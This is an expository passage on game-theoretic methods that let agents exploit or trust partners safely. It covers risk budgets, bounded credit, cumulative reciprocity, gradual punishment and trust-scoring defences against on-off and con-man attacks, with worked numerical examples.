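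Hidden information makes a gift harder to measure. If a poker opponent reveals a bad bet with a king, the agent learns nothing about how the opponent would have bet with a jack. The agent therefore assumes that the opponent would have played every other situation in the way that hurts the agent most, and counts only the mistake it saw as a gift.

Within the rule, an agent can move as far as the account allows in every round, as in the table, or play safe until the account covers the exposure of a full best response.

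### Games without gifts

Ordinary matching pennies contains no gifts. A fair coin averages zero against every partner, so the account never leaves zero and the agent keeps tossing the coin. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that risks only its winnings still plays paper just a third of the time, even after its partner has played rock a thousand times in a row. Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2025) note in *Best of Both Worlds* that this happens in any symmetric zero-sum game whose safe strategy uses every action.

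McCracken and Bowling's earlier method, Safe Policy Selection, avoids the problem by adding a small unearned allowance to the account each round. Damer and Gini (2017), in *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, use an allowance of 1/*t* points in round *t*. Over 1,000 rounds this adds up to about 7.5 points, an average of less than a hundredth of a point per round. This average shrinks towards zero as play continues, so the agent is safe in the long run. Jeary and Turrini see a drawback in games of fixed length, where the agent may still fall short of its minimax value when play ends.

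Müller and colleagues show that an agent can exploit a partner's weakness with only a fixed allowance for total expected losses. Their agent mostly plays the safe strategy and gives a tiny weight to a no-regret learner. When the safe strategy has missed enough winnings, the agent doubles the learner's weight and restarts the learner. Each stage's expected losses are small enough for the gains of earlier stages to cover them. In rock-paper-scissors, the agent's expected total loss is at most 2 points, however long the game lasts, yet its winnings from a partner with a fixed weakness eventually grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

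This works even if the agent sees only its own payoffs. The safe strategy already tries every action, so the agent can learn about all of them without taking extra risks. But the learning is slow. In a game of 10,000 rounds against a partner who always plays rock, the published settings imply an initial weight of about 0.2 per cent on the learner. That weight doubles roughly every 1,800 rounds and reaches only about 7 per cent by the end. In a game of a million rounds, the agent would rely fully on the learner a little under a quarter of the way through.

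### Allowing for other partners

An agent can work with a range of opponent models instead of hedging a single one. *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* (Wang, Boularias and colleagues, 2011) describes an agent that keeps a set of strategies containing the partner's real one with high probability. The agent prepares for the most damaging strategy in the set, which shrinks as evidence accumulates.

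Suppose a partner in matching pennies has played heads in seven of ten rounds. A 95 per cent confidence interval for its true rate of heads runs from about 0.4 to 0.9, which includes one half, so the agent should keep tossing a fair coin. After 70 heads in 100 rounds, the interval narrows to about 0.61 to 0.79. The agent can now play heads every time and expect to average at least 0.22 points a round.

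This protects the agent against reading too much into a small sample. It protects less well against a partner who played 70 heads in order to switch to tails, because the interval accurately describes past play and the partner is about to change. As Damer and Gini describe the method, the agent switches to its minimax strategy when the partner stops being predictable, so it loses only in the rounds before it detects the change.

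The anomaly detector in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* deals with partners that the agent's models can't represent, such as the schemer who posed as a random sender and then kept repeating one low offer. If there are ten possible offers, a truly random sender has a one-in-a-billion chance of making ten offers that are all the same.

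A detector that compares the overall pattern of offers with the expected one can raise an alarm without any theory of what the sender is doing. When it does, the agent stops acting on its beliefs and switches to a defensive policy, such as refusing further offers. This threat gives a manipulative sender a reason to pass for a random one, which requires making generous offers as well as mean ones. In the paper's simulations, the detector led to more equal outcomes and less exploitation by agents that reasoned more deeply. However, an honest partner who behaves unusually may also set off the alarm, and both sides then lose from the refusals.

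### Checking a strategy before playing it

In large games, nobody can compute an exact safe strategy, so the minimax value is not available as a baseline. Jeary and Turrini instead measure gifts and exposure from the worst case of the agent's starting strategy. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) similarly requires only that adapting to an opponent not make the agent more exploitable, since strategies computed for large games are already exploitable.

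An agent can also recalculate its strategy during play for the part of the game it has reached. *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement* (2022) presents a method for this. A setting adjusts the agent smoothly between caution and exploitation, and there is a proven limit on how much an opponent can exploit the agent in return.

*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* adds a check before each change of strategy. The agent counts how often its opponent takes each action in similar situations. It treats a difference from equilibrium as a weakness only when a confidence interval lies clearly to one side of the equilibrium rate. It then assumes the smallest weakness consistent with that interval. From this model it computes restricted responses at several values of *p*, calculates the exposure of each exactly, and rejects any whose exposure exceeds a fixed budget. A wrong model can therefore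 reduce the agent's gains but can't raise its exposure above the budget.

The main tests used Leduc hold'em, a very small poker game, with an exposure budget of 0.15 chips a hand. Against 24 scripted opponents, the agent was gaining an average of 0.209 chips a hand by the end of 800 hands, while an agent that knew each opponent's strategy could gain 1.169. An alternative that used the same model but switched at random between the safe strategy and a full best response gained slightly more, at 0.227 chips, but its exposure reached 2.04 chips, almost 14 times the budget.

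In one bait-and-switch test, the opponent showed a clear weakness, waited for the agent to respond, and then played its best response to the agent. The agent lost 0.009 chips a hand over the whole match, while the same system without a budget lost 1.25.

The agent's caution makes it slow to find subtle weaknesses. Of 12 opponents who deviated slightly in many situations, it had begun to exploit one after 800 hands, five after 2,400 and seven after 5,000. The check also requires a game small enough to search completely.

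Gathering evidence is itself risky, since a poker player usually has to stay in the hand to see the opponent's cards. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) therefore applies the same kind of limit to the moves an agent makes to learn.

### Games with shared interests

In a zero-sum game, a partner that pursues its own interests also does the agent as much harm as it can. In other games, a self-interested partner can behave very differently from a hostile one, and an agent that prepares only for hostility will miss opportunities. Damer and Gini's restricted Stackelberg response handles the two separately. The agent assumes that its partner follows the prediction with probability *w* and otherwise plays whatever is best for the partner. A second setting, *r*, limits how far the agent's worst-case payoff may fall below its minimax value.

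The main example is a five-move version of rock-paper-scissors in which certain pairs of moves benefit both players. If the agent predicts rock, one mixed strategy earns it 0.7 points whether the partner plays rock or best-responds. The best response to rock earns 1.5 if the partner plays rock but loses 0.5 if the partner best-responds. Switching from the mixed strategy to this response therefore gains the agent 0.8 if the prediction is right and loses it 1.2 otherwise, so it should switch when *w*, the probability that the prediction is right, passes 0.6. The agent estimates *w* by comparing how well the prediction explains the partner's moves so far with how well self-interest explains them.

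The traveller's dilemma most clearly shows the advantage of expecting a self-interested partner over preparing for an enemy. Each player names a number from 1 to 10, and both receive the lower of the two. If the numbers differ, the player who named the lower one gets an extra point and the other loses one. Naming 1 guarantees the agent at least one point. If a self-interested partner knows the agent will name 10, it will name 9 or 10, which gives the agent at least 8. A spiteful partner could name 1 and leave the agent with nothing, so by naming 10 the agent risks one guaranteed point to gain at least seven more.

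In Damer and Gini's simulations, agents using the restricted Stackelberg response did well in this game against a best-responding partner. Those using Safe Policy Selection gradually sank to the minimum, and those using the restricted Nash response got there quickly. The restricted Nash response requires the agent to best-respond to its partner too, so each player undercuts the other. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) offers another extension to games with shared interests, including those with more than two players, by assuming that each opponent either behaves as modeled or plays a best response.

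Neither approach produces cooperation in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, because a self-interested partner does best by defecting, no matter what the agent commits to. To get cooperation, the agent has to make its later moves depend on what the partner does.

### Safe without cooperating

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that always defects is safe because it never gets less than its minimax value of 1 point, but it forgoes 2 points a round with a partner who would have cooperated. Two agents that risk only the points they have won above this value will never start cooperating with each other. Both start with nothing to risk, so both defect, and neither ever wins more than the minimax value.

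In the stag hunt, hunting hare earns 3 points whatever the partner does, so there are no gifts. An agent that risks only its winnings will never hunt a stag, even though its partner would gain nothing by deceiving it.

A small allowance can fix this. Cooperating once in the prisoner's dilemma risks 1 point, because the agent may get 0 instead of 1. If two agents each start with an allowance of 1 and use it to cooperate, both earn 3 in the first round and have 2 more points in their accounts. A partner who always defects can take the initial point but no more. The stag hunt requires a starting allowance of 3. An algorithm called ARCTIC applies this kind of budget to cooperation.

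The account creates a different problem once cooperation is under way. Unlike in a zero-sum game, the partner can add to the agent's account while doing well itself. After ten rounds of mutual cooperation, the account has grown by 20 points. If the partner then defects while the agent keeps cooperating, the account loses 1 point per round and runs out after 20 rounds. The agent ends with 30 points from 30 rounds, exactly its minimax value. The partner gets 130, compared with the 90 it would have got by cooperating throughout.

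An agent would spend its whole account this way only if it was slow to revise its model, but Damer and Gini saw a similar delay in their five-move game. One opponent kept to its initial strategy for 50 rounds and then switched to a best response to the agent's past play. By then, agents using Safe Policy Selection had built up a very large risk budget, so it didn't restrain them after the switch, and they changed their play only when their predictions reflected the switch.

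## Bounded credit: capping what a partner can take

An agent can keep its risk budget from growing so large by capping it. Bounded credit limits how much the agent is willing to lose to a partner at any moment, and the limit rises only with what the partner has delivered. A shopkeeper does this by letting a new customer run up a small tab, then a larger one once the customer has paid a few bills.

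Suppose an agent in the prisoner's dilemma cooperates whenever its account holds at least 1 point, the most it can lose by cooperating once. Without a cap, ten rounds of mutual cooperation would leave it willing to lose 20 points. If it caps the account at 3 points, it is willing to lose only 3, even after ten thousand rounds. If the partner then starts defecting, the agent cooperates for three more rounds and then stops.

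The loss is the same whether or not the partner planned the betrayal, so the agent doesn't have to work out whether it was planned. If the agent also opens with 3 points of credit, no partner can push the agent's total more than 3 points below what it could have guaranteed itself. A sincere partner who cooperates for 50 rounds brings the agent 100 points more than mutual defection would, so the credit is worth offering if more than about three partners in 100 are sincere. The agent still needs a rough idea of how common sincere partners are, but no evidence about this particular partner.

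### Investing in cooperation

*Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation* (Roman, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) shows that no agent can be both perfectly safe and perfectly cooperative. Perfect safety in the prisoner's dilemma requires constant defection, while getting the most from a partner who rewards cooperation requires constant cooperation. But the conflict fades in a long game, because the agent can reinvest what it earns from cooperation. "Risk capital" is the paper's term for the amount an agent is willing to lose.

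In each round, the agent's chance of cooperating is limited to its risk capital divided by what one betrayal would lose it. Suppose the partner rewards the agent in proportion to how likely it was to cooperate in the round before. Let *C* be the reward for full cooperation divided by the loss from a betrayal. If the agent always cooperates as much as it safely can, its chance of cooperating in round *t* is

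chance in round *t* = chance in round *t* − 1 + *C* × chance in round *t* − 2

When *C* is 1, the chance of cooperating in each round is the sum of the chances in the previous two rounds. An agent whose starting budget covers a hundredth of a betrayal cooperates with probability 1 per cent, then 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 13 per cent, and so on. The chance grows each round by a factor that approaches the golden ratio, about 1.618, and the agent reaches full cooperation in about 10 rounds. A budget a hundred times smaller doubles the wait to about 20 rounds. For any *C*, the growth factor approaches (1 + √(1 + 4*C*))/2, so if *C* is 2, the chance roughly doubles each round and the first agent reaches full cooperation in about seven rounds. The delay doesn't depend on the length of the game, so it matters little over 1,000 rounds.

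This calculation assumes that the partner can tell how likely the agent was to cooperate. If the agent has a 2 per cent chance of cooperating, a partner who sees only its moves will nearly always see it defect, and may reasonably conclude that it is hostile.

ARCTIC, the algorithm that Roman and colleagues built on this idea, keeps a budget ε between 0 and 1. In each round, the agent acts as if its partner were an enemy with probability 1 − ε and a player who rewards cooperation with probability ε. It plays its best strategy against that mixture and then updates the budget:

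new ε = ε + expected payoff − minimax value, up to a maximum of 1

Apart from the ceiling, this is the rule of risking only what the agent has won. Roman and colleagues scale the payoffs so that a lone defector gets 1 point and its victim gets 0, mutual cooperation earns each player 0.75, and mutual defection earns each 0.25. The agent therefore loses 0.25 points per betrayal, and a full budget covers four betrayals in a row.

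They trained neural networks to play this way and compared them with an unguarded cooperator, a network trained to expect rewards for cooperating but given no budget. The table shows average scores over 100 rounds. Full cooperation would earn each player 75 points in the prisoner's dilemma and 100 in their version of the stag hunt. Mutual defection would earn each player 25 in both games.

| Agent | Prisoner's dilemma, against a defector | Prisoner's dilemma, against its own kind | Stag hunt, against a defector | Stag hunt, against its own kind |
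|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguarded cooperator | 9.9 | 55.2 | 0.3 | 98.7 |
| ARCTIC, no opening budget | 24.8 | 34.1 | 24.9 | 27.0 |
| ARCTIC, opening budget of 1 | 24.6 | 45.4 | 24.6 | 73.4 |

The budget protected the agent from defectors almost completely, but it didn't lead to much cooperation between two cautious agents. Judging by the scores, two ARCTIC agents without an opening budget cooperated in only about 18 per cent of rounds in the prisoner's dilemma. Neither had any budget to risk at first, so presumably some of their moves were random, and an accidental act of cooperation adds to the other player's budget.

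When the agents started with a full budget, their scores against each other rose by 11 points in the prisoner's dilemma and 46 in the stag hunt, and they lost only about 0.2 points more to a defector. Caution explains only part of the remaining shortfall in the prisoner's dilemma. The researchers trained the networks to expect rewards for cooperating at least half the time, and the networks cooperated only slightly more often than that. Even two unguarded cooperators earned only 55.2 points each.

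### Staying within the limit

ARCTIC protects the agent against enemies, but not against a partner who wants more than a fair share. Roman and colleagues acknowledge that such a partner can take most of the gains from cooperation as long as the agent stays above its minimax value.

In the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a betrayal takes 1 point from the agent's account, described at the start of this section, and a round of mutual cooperation puts 2 back. If the account has a ceiling of 3, a partner can defect twice, cooperate once to refill it, and repeat this for ever. The table shows the most profitable pattern against each ceiling.

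| Ceiling on the account | Partner's best pattern | Partner's average | Agent's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | Defect once, cooperate once | 4 | 1.5 |
| 3 or more | Defect twice, cooperate once | 4.33 | 1 |

The partner's 4.33 points are also the limit that the score of Press and Dyson's extortioner approaches as its extortion factor grows. The agent never loses more than its cap in any run of betrayals, but it ends up with no more than it could have guaranteed itself by always defecting.

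A ceiling of 1 removes the problem, but if the agent opens with 1 point of credit, the rule becomes tit for tat, which doesn't tolerate accidents. To forgive mistakes without inviting this kind of exploitation, the agent has to change how credit is restored, because under the current rule the partner can regain the credit it lost through betrayal by cooperating in rounds that also benefit it.

### Counting defections instead of points

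Li, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution of cooperation through cumulative reciprocity*, propose a strategy that counts how often each player has defected since the game began. The agent cooperates unless

partner's defections − agent's defections > Δ

where Δ is its tolerance. If Δ is 2, a partner can defect three times without reply. The difference is then 3, and the agent defects until the partner brings it back to 2 by cooperating while the agent defects. Mutual cooperation leaves the difference unchanged, so a partner who has used up its allowance can't refill it at no cost to itself. Each further unanswered defection has to follow a round in which the partner took the loss.

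In the prisoner's dilemma, the partner's lead in points is always 5 times the difference in defections. With a tolerance of 2, the lead can't exceed 15 points however long the game lasts, so after 1,000 rounds it is at most 0.015 points a round. Li and colleagues prove that the two players' long-run averages are equal whatever the partner does, even when moves sometimes go wrong. With a tolerance of zero and no errors, the strategy is tit for tat.

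The tolerance matters when players make mistakes, because two cumulative reciprocators keep cooperating after errors that would make two tit for tat players retaliate against each other. If each intended move goes wrong 1 per cent of the time and both players have a tolerance of 1, Li and colleagues' formula gives a cooperation rate of 98.7 per cent, compared with a maximum possible rate of 99 per cent with that many errors.

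They also simulated evolution, with cumulative reciprocity competing against 14,641 strategies that respond only to the last round. With the usual payoffs, it took over most of the population. It remained the most common strategy until the reward for mutual cooperation rose from 3 to about 3.6, and win-stay, lose-shift did better when the reward was above 3.675. Each of these two strategies cooperates well with copies of itself, but when they play each other and errors occur, all four outcomes of the prisoner's dilemma come up equally often, and each player averages only 2.25 points.

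In an experiment with 172 people, Li and colleagues compared players' decisions over 20 rounds with the predictions of eight strategies. When moves always went as intended, all eight predicted the decisions equally well. When 10 per cent of moves went wrong, only cumulative reciprocity, with a tolerance of 3, predicted every decision of a substantial share of players. However, the screen showed players how often each side had cooperated so far, which made a running balance easy to keep and may have encouraged them to keep one.

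Cumulative reciprocity gives every partner the same tolerance from the first round. Zhang, Wu and Wang (2024), in *Adaptive coordination promotes collective cooperation in repeated social dilemmas*, make the partner earn it. Their agent starts to cooperate after a set number of rounds in which both players made the same move. After *t* more matching rounds, it tolerates a single mismatch, and the partner must then complete another *t* matching rounds to earn the next one. (A related strategy in *Evolutionary dynamics under coordinated reciprocity* (2025) also tracks how consistently the players' actions have matched over the whole game.)

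Two such agents recover from errors much better than stricter agents that require a new run of matching moves after every mismatch. But a partner who knows the rule can use each earned exception to defect without punishment. If *t* is 5, the partner can defect every sixth round and average 3.33 points, while the agent averages 2.5. If *t* is 20, the partner averages only 3.10, but the agent is also less forgiving of accidents. Earned tolerance limits this exploitation but doesn't stop it, whereas cumulative reciprocity fixes the lifetime allowance.

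### Raising the stakes

When cooperation comes in degrees, an agent can limit its credit by starting small. In the raise-the-stakes strategy, a player makes a small investment at the first meeting and a larger one each time the partner matches it. The strategy can spread among players who give nothing, and it is hard to exploit. It also avoids the signalling problem in ARCTIC's calculation, because a partner can see a small gift but not a small probability of a large one.

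People seem to do something similar. *The development of cooperative relationships* reports an experiment in which players chose how much money to give a partner, and the experimenters doubled each gift. Players gave more as the rounds went on, both with a partner who chose freely and with a stooge who returned the same amount. They also closely followed changes in what the partner gave. Tracking these changes is a useful defence when partners can vary how much they give, because a partner can cheat by giving slightly less each time instead of refusing outright.

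When stakes rise over time, a partner can gain more by postponing betrayal, as in Sobel's model. How much the betrayal hurts the agent depends on how fast the stakes rise. In the following example, each gift is worth twice as much to the receiver as to the giver, and the partner matches the agent's gifts for four rounds but gives nothing in the fifth.

| How the agent raises its gift | Agent's five gifts | Gain in first four rounds | Loss in fifth round | Agent's total |
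|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 1 each round | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 10 | 5 | +5 |
| Doubles each round | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 15 | 16 | −1 |
| Triples each round | 1, 3, 9, 27, 81 | 40 | 81 | −41 |

If the agent doubles its gift each time, the next gift equals everything it has gained so far plus the first gift, so its total loss is 1, the size of that first gift, whenever the betrayal comes. Doubling is the fastest steady growth that limits the loss to 1 in this game. Sobel's enemy did so much damage partly because the stakes tripled. If they had doubled from 1, it would have given 7 points before taking 8, instead of 13 before taking 27.

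The partner may still find betrayal attractive. In the doubling case, it earns 15 points in the first four rounds and another 32 in the fifth. A cap limits what the agent loses, but the partner may value what it takes far more highly. The cap deters betrayal only if the partner expects enough from later rounds to prefer staying.

In *Starting small and renegotiation* (1999), the economist Joel Watson models two partners who are unsure of each other. They jointly choose how much to put at risk, while each decides privately whether to cooperate or betray. Watson proves that only one equilibrium, in which the partners start small, passes a demanding test of whether they would stick to their plan if they could renegotiate it.

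*Starting Small and Commitment* looks at the most efficient equilibria of such a partnership. In these, too, the stakes generally start small, but trustworthy and untrustworthy partners reveal their types quickly. Two trustworthy partners can establish cooperation however pessimistic they are about each other at first, because they can choose a first step small enough for both to accept.

### Exchanging favours for chips

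Neighbours and colleagues often do each other favours at irregular times, and one may give much more than the other for a while without any bad faith. Olszewski and Safronov (2018), in *Efficient cooperation by exchanging favors*, analyse a way of tracking favours that works like a small supply of private money.

In their main example, at most one of two players receives a dollar in each round, and both are equally likely to receive it. The dollar is worth more to the other player than to the one who receives it, so both do better in the long run if they always give it away. But neither can see whether the other has received a dollar. Each player starts with *n* chips. A player who gives a dollar receives a chip, and a player who runs out of chips gets no more favours until it does one.

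The agent therefore doesn't need to know whether a partner who gives nothing is selfish or has nothing to give. If the chips start out evenly split, the agent will do at most *n* more favours than it receives. Even if the partner has saved up every chip, the agent will do at most 2*n* favours in a row without getting one back.

The cap also makes the players miss some worthwhile favours, because a player who holds every chip keeps the next dollar. With *n* chips each, the players miss one favour in 2*n* + 1 in the long run, which is about 9 per cent with five chips each and about 2.4 per cent with 20. Olszewski and Safronov prove that the players can come as close as they like to full efficiency if they are patient enough and have enough chips.

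Players need patience because an extra chip is worth less to someone who already has many. Suppose each dollar a player gives up is worth $3 to the receiver. For very patient players with five chips each, the last available chip is worth about $1.18 to the player who gives up a dollar for it. With 20 chips each, it is worth only about $1.05. A larger supply makes cooperation smoother but gives a player who already has most of the chips less reason to do another favour.

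The simple version, in which one favour always earns one chip, relies on a symmetrical game between two players who can each be in only two situations, such as having a dollar or not. Asymmetrical games need lotteries for chips, and with more than two situations, the simple scheme may achieve no more than repeating a one-round equilibrium. In *Trading favors*, Hopenhayn and Hauser study a more flexible arrangement for the same kind of partnership, in which the number of future favours owed for a favour today depends on past exchanges. Olszewski and Safronov report that Hopenhayn and Hauser's improvements include letting chips gain or lose value over time, and that numerical examples show large gains in efficiency. But if debts shrink with time, a partner can escape some of what it owes by waiting.

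### New identities

All these accounts assume that the agent knows who its partner is. In *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity* (2019), two members of a large population cooperate only if both have fewer than *K* defections on record. This allowance keeps a few accidental defections from ruining a player's reputation. But every newcomer starts with a clean record, so a player who could return as a newcomer could use the allowance repeatedly, much as Kerr and Cohen's simulated cheats kept opening new seller accounts.

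Small opening credit makes a new identity less valuable. In the game with doubled gifts, suppose the agent gives 10 to everyone from the first round. A partner who takes the gift, gives nothing and returns under a new name each round gets 20 points a round, twice what it would earn by staying and matching the gifts. If the agent instead starts at 1 and adds 1 a round up to a limit of 10, the same partner gets only 2 points a round. Even if it cooperates for a while before leaving, its average stays below the 10 points a round that lasting cooperation eventually brings. If it matches the gifts for 19 rounds, then keeps the 20th and leaves, it averages 8.25.

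Because of this protection, each honest newcomer earns 45 points less over the first nine rounds than it would have if the agent had given 10 from the start, and the agent forgoes the same amount. That loss is reasonable if partners stay for hundreds of rounds, but if they rarely meet more than ten times, it removes much of the benefit of cooperating.

Someone who can easily create identities can also use many of them at once. With a cap of 3 points per partner, an agent can still lose 3,000 points to a thousand false partners. The agent could limit its total risk across all newcomers, but the false partners could then use up the credit and leave none for the honest ones.

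## Cautious re-trust: slow recovery after a betrayal

Bounded credit limits what a partner can take in one run of betrayals, but not how soon the partner can start another. Cautious re-trust means restoring trust after a betrayal more slowly, or on stricter terms, than the agent first gave it. An agent can use either without the other. A shopkeeper might limit every customer to a small tab but reopen it the day after a default, or allow large tabs but make defaulters pay cash for a year.

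The agent can be cautious in several ways, and each assumes something about the partner. Lengthening the probation after each offence assumes that honest partners seldom offend, so a long record of offences is a sign of intent. Remembering bad conduct longer than good assumes that a partner's worst behaviour predicts what it will do when it next has the chance. Demanding restitution before forgiving assumes that a partner who means to stay will think it worthwhile and a cheat won't. Permanent exclusion, as in grim trigger, assumes that the partner never defects by accident and will never reform.

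### Remembering bad conduct longer

Much of the work on this problem concerns networks of small wireless devices that pass on each other's messages. A hostile device can drop some of the messages it receives, so each device keeps a trust score for its neighbours. In an on-off attack, a hostile device alternates between periods of good and bad behaviour to keep its score acceptable. The con-man attack is an on-off attack in which each bad period lasts one round.

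Most scoring methods gradually forget old behaviour, and an attacker can take advantage of either fast or slow forgetting. Yan Sun and colleagues proposed adaptive forgetting, in which the agent forgets quickly while it trusts the partner and slowly while it doesn't. Suppose the agent sees ten actions in each period and calculates

trust = (good actions + 1) / (all actions + 2)

The agent shrinks its old counts of good and bad actions before adding those from a new period. The table uses invented settings for a partner that behaves well for a long time, then badly for three periods, then well again. The agent trusts the partner while the score is above one half.

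| Share of the old record kept each period | Bad periods before the agent stops trusting | Good periods before it trusts again |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 7, so it never reacts to this attack | None needed |
| 20% while trusting, 90% while not | 1 | 3 |

Adaptive forgetting lowers trust quickly and restores it more slowly. But once the score passes one half, the agent starts forgetting quickly again, and two periods later it has almost no record of the attack. With these settings, a partner who misbehaves every second period needs only one good period to regain trust each time, and can repeat this indefinitely.

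Srivatsa, Xiong and Liu (2005), in *TrustGuard*, instead add a penalty for sudden drops. With one of their settings, the score is

score = 0.2 × current behaviour + 0.8 × past average + *w* × (current behaviour − past average)

where *w* is 0.05 if the partner is doing better than its average and 0.2 if it is doing worse. Behaviour is the share of transactions the partner completes honestly. The next table follows a cheater who is honest for five periods, dishonest for five and so on, taking the past average over the previous five periods.

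| | First period | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score while honest | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Score while dishonest | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.12 |

The cheater is honest half the time, and its average score is 0.455. If *w* were the same in both directions, the average would be exactly 0.5, so the penalty accounts for the whole difference. The difference is small, but the timing also matters, because the score falls from 0.85 to 0.60 in the first dishonest period.

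Srivatsa and colleagues measure the burden on a cheater as the average gap between how well it behaves and how far the system trusts it. They simulated cheaters who changed their behaviour every ten periods. When the system's memory covered 15 periods, the burden was about three times as large as with a memory of ten, and almost five times as large as with a memory of five. Under a simple average with no special treatment of drops, the burden was almost zero whatever the length of the memory.

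A cheater who knows the length of the memory can time its cycle so that each bad phase has dropped out of the record by the time the next one begins. Switching at random intervals cost the cheater 2.28 times as much as switching regularly, and varying its behaviour smoothly cost 1.36 times as much. Smooth variation did worse than regular switching because it gave up the profitable moment when behaviour has just collapsed but trust is still high.

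A longer memory can slow recovery, but it takes more storage and computation. Srivatsa and colleagues save space by keeping detailed records of recent periods and averages over increasingly long stretches of the past, so that eight stored numbers can cover 256 periods. In their simulation, a cheater who had behaved badly for 100 periods could regain trust within ten periods under a ten-period memory, but not under this one. A cheater who behaves well for 256 periods still starts afresh. A long memory also helps little if the agent rarely sees the partner act. *An Efficient Recommendation Filtering-based Trust Model for Securing Internet of Things* (2025) notes that a fixed window may contain too few ratings of a device that seldom operates.

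### Making every repair slower than the last

None of these methods keeps count of betrayals, so a cheater can repair its score again and again on the same terms. Salehi-Abari and White changed Yu and Singh's method to prevent this. In their con-resistant version, called AER, the weights of a cooperation (α) and of a defection (β, which is negative) both change after every defection:

new α = α × (1 − |β|)

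new β = β − γ × (1 + β)

γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast the agent becomes less forgiving, and both formulas use the old β. After each offence, cooperation therefore counts for less and defection for more. The number of cooperations needed to repair a betrayal is still ln(1 + β)/ln(1 − α), calculated with the new weights.

The table uses the same cautious settings as before, α = 0.05 and β = −0.5, with γ = 0.1. In the original method, every repair took 14 cooperations under those values of α and β.

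| Betrayal | α afterwards | β afterwards | Cooperations needed to return to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.0250 | −0.550 | 32 |
| Second | 0.0113 | −0.595 | 80 |
| Third | 0.0046 | −0.636 | 221 |
| Fourth | 0.0017 | −0.672 | 671 |
| Fifth | 0.0005 | −0.705 | 2,239 |

A con-man that betrays the agent every time its score is back at 0.8 can do so 67 times in 1,000 rounds under the original method and four times under AER. Salehi-Abari and White prove that the number of cooperations needed to recover from a betrayal rises each time, whatever the starting weights, and has no upper limit. A con-man therefore cannot keep regaining trust with a fixed cycle. It can always do so by lengthening the cycle, but it soon has to cooperate for so long between betrayals that they may do the agent little harm.

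AER still allows the first betrayal, which could be very large. It also assumes the partner can't return under a new name, since a newcomer gets the original weights. Bounded credit addresses the first weakness directly and makes the second less profitable to exploit.

### Gradual

In the prisoner's dilemma, a strategy called Gradual punishes each defection more heavily than the last. After the partner's first defection, it defects once and then cooperates twice. After the *n*th, it defects *n* times and then cooperates twice. The two cooperative moves give the partner a chance to resume cooperating.

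Suppose a cheater defects, cooperates throughout the punishment and the two peaceful rounds, and then defects again. Its *n*th cycle lasts *n* + 3 rounds and earns it 11 points: 5 for the betrayal, none during the punishment and 6 in the peaceful rounds. Steady cooperation would have earned 3*n* + 9. The cheater therefore loses 1 point on its first betrayal, 4 on the second, 7 on the third and 28 on the tenth. Against tit for tat, it would lose only 1 point each time, no matter how often it defected.

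Beaufils, Delahaye and Mathieu, in *Complete Classes of Strategies for the Classical Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested Gradual in simulated evolution. To avoid choosing its opponents by hand, they filled each population with every possible strategy of a given simple design, such as every rule that responds only to the two players' last moves, and then added Gradual. It finished ahead of tit for tat in five of the seven populations, level in one and behind in one.

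The same results are evidence against permanent exclusion. In the four largest populations, which had between 64 and 1,024 strategies, grim trigger finished 21st, 37th, 13th and 32nd, while Gradual finished 5th, 6th, 1st and 1st. Many of the generated strategies defect at some point but will cooperate afterwards, and grim trigger never cooperates with any of them again. Harsher versions of Gradual sometimes did better than the original, including one that answers the *n*th offence with *n*⁴ defections. But every move in these simulations went as intended, so no partner was ever punished for an accidental defection.

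### When honest partners make mistakes

The main objection to slow forgiveness is that it handles noise badly. Suppose two agents each stop cooperating after any defection until they see two good rounds in a row. If one defects by accident, the other stops cooperating. The first sees this as a defection and stops too. By the third round both are defecting, each waiting for the other to cooperate, and they stay that way until further accidents happen to release them.

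Punishments of fixed length avoid this trap because they end on their own. If two Gradual players ignore defections during their own punishments and peaceful rounds, the first accident causes one retaliation in each direction. The second retaliation falls in the other player's peaceful rounds and is ignored, so both cooperate again. But the punishments still grow with each accident. The tenth causes nine rounds of mutual defection, and the fiftieth causes 49. If each player's moves go wrong 1 per cent of the time, accidents come about 50 rounds apart, so after nearly 4,000 rounds the two players spend about as long punishing each other as cooperating.

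AER has the same difficulty. With the settings in the table above, an honest partner who fails once in 100 rounds needs 80 cooperations in a row after its second failure, and has a 45 per cent chance of completing them. After the third failure it needs 221, and the chance falls to 11 per cent. After the fourth, the chance is about one in 850. An agent that never relaxes its weights will therefore eventually treat almost any long-standing partner as a con-man.

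How long the agent should withhold cooperation depends on how common accidents are, as a simple model with invented numbers shows. Half of the agent's partners are honest but defect by accident with a fixed probability in each round. The other half defect as soon as the agent trusts them. After any defection, both players defect for *k* rounds, and then the agent cooperates again. If *e* is the accident rate, the agent's long-run average is

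with honest partners: (3 − 3*e* + *ke*)/(1 + *ke*)

with cheats: *k*/(*k* + 1)

The table gives the agent's average across both kinds of partner.

| Accidents per round | 2 rounds of punishment | 7 rounds | 22 rounds | Permanent exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.83 | 1.94 | 1.98 | **2.00** |
| 0.1% | 1.83 | 1.93 | **1.96** | 1.00 |
| 1% | 1.80 | **1.86** | 1.79 | 1.00 |
| 10% | **1.54** | 1.44 | 1.24 | 1.00 |

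Permanent exclusion is the best punishment if accidents never happen, but any accidents make it the worst if the game is long enough. The best punishment falls from 22 rounds to two as the accident rate rises from 0.1 to 10 per cent, though the exact figures depend on the share of cheats. When accidents are rare, being slightly too harsh or too lenient matters little, since results in the 0.1 per cent row vary by only 0.13 points between punishments of two and 22 rounds.

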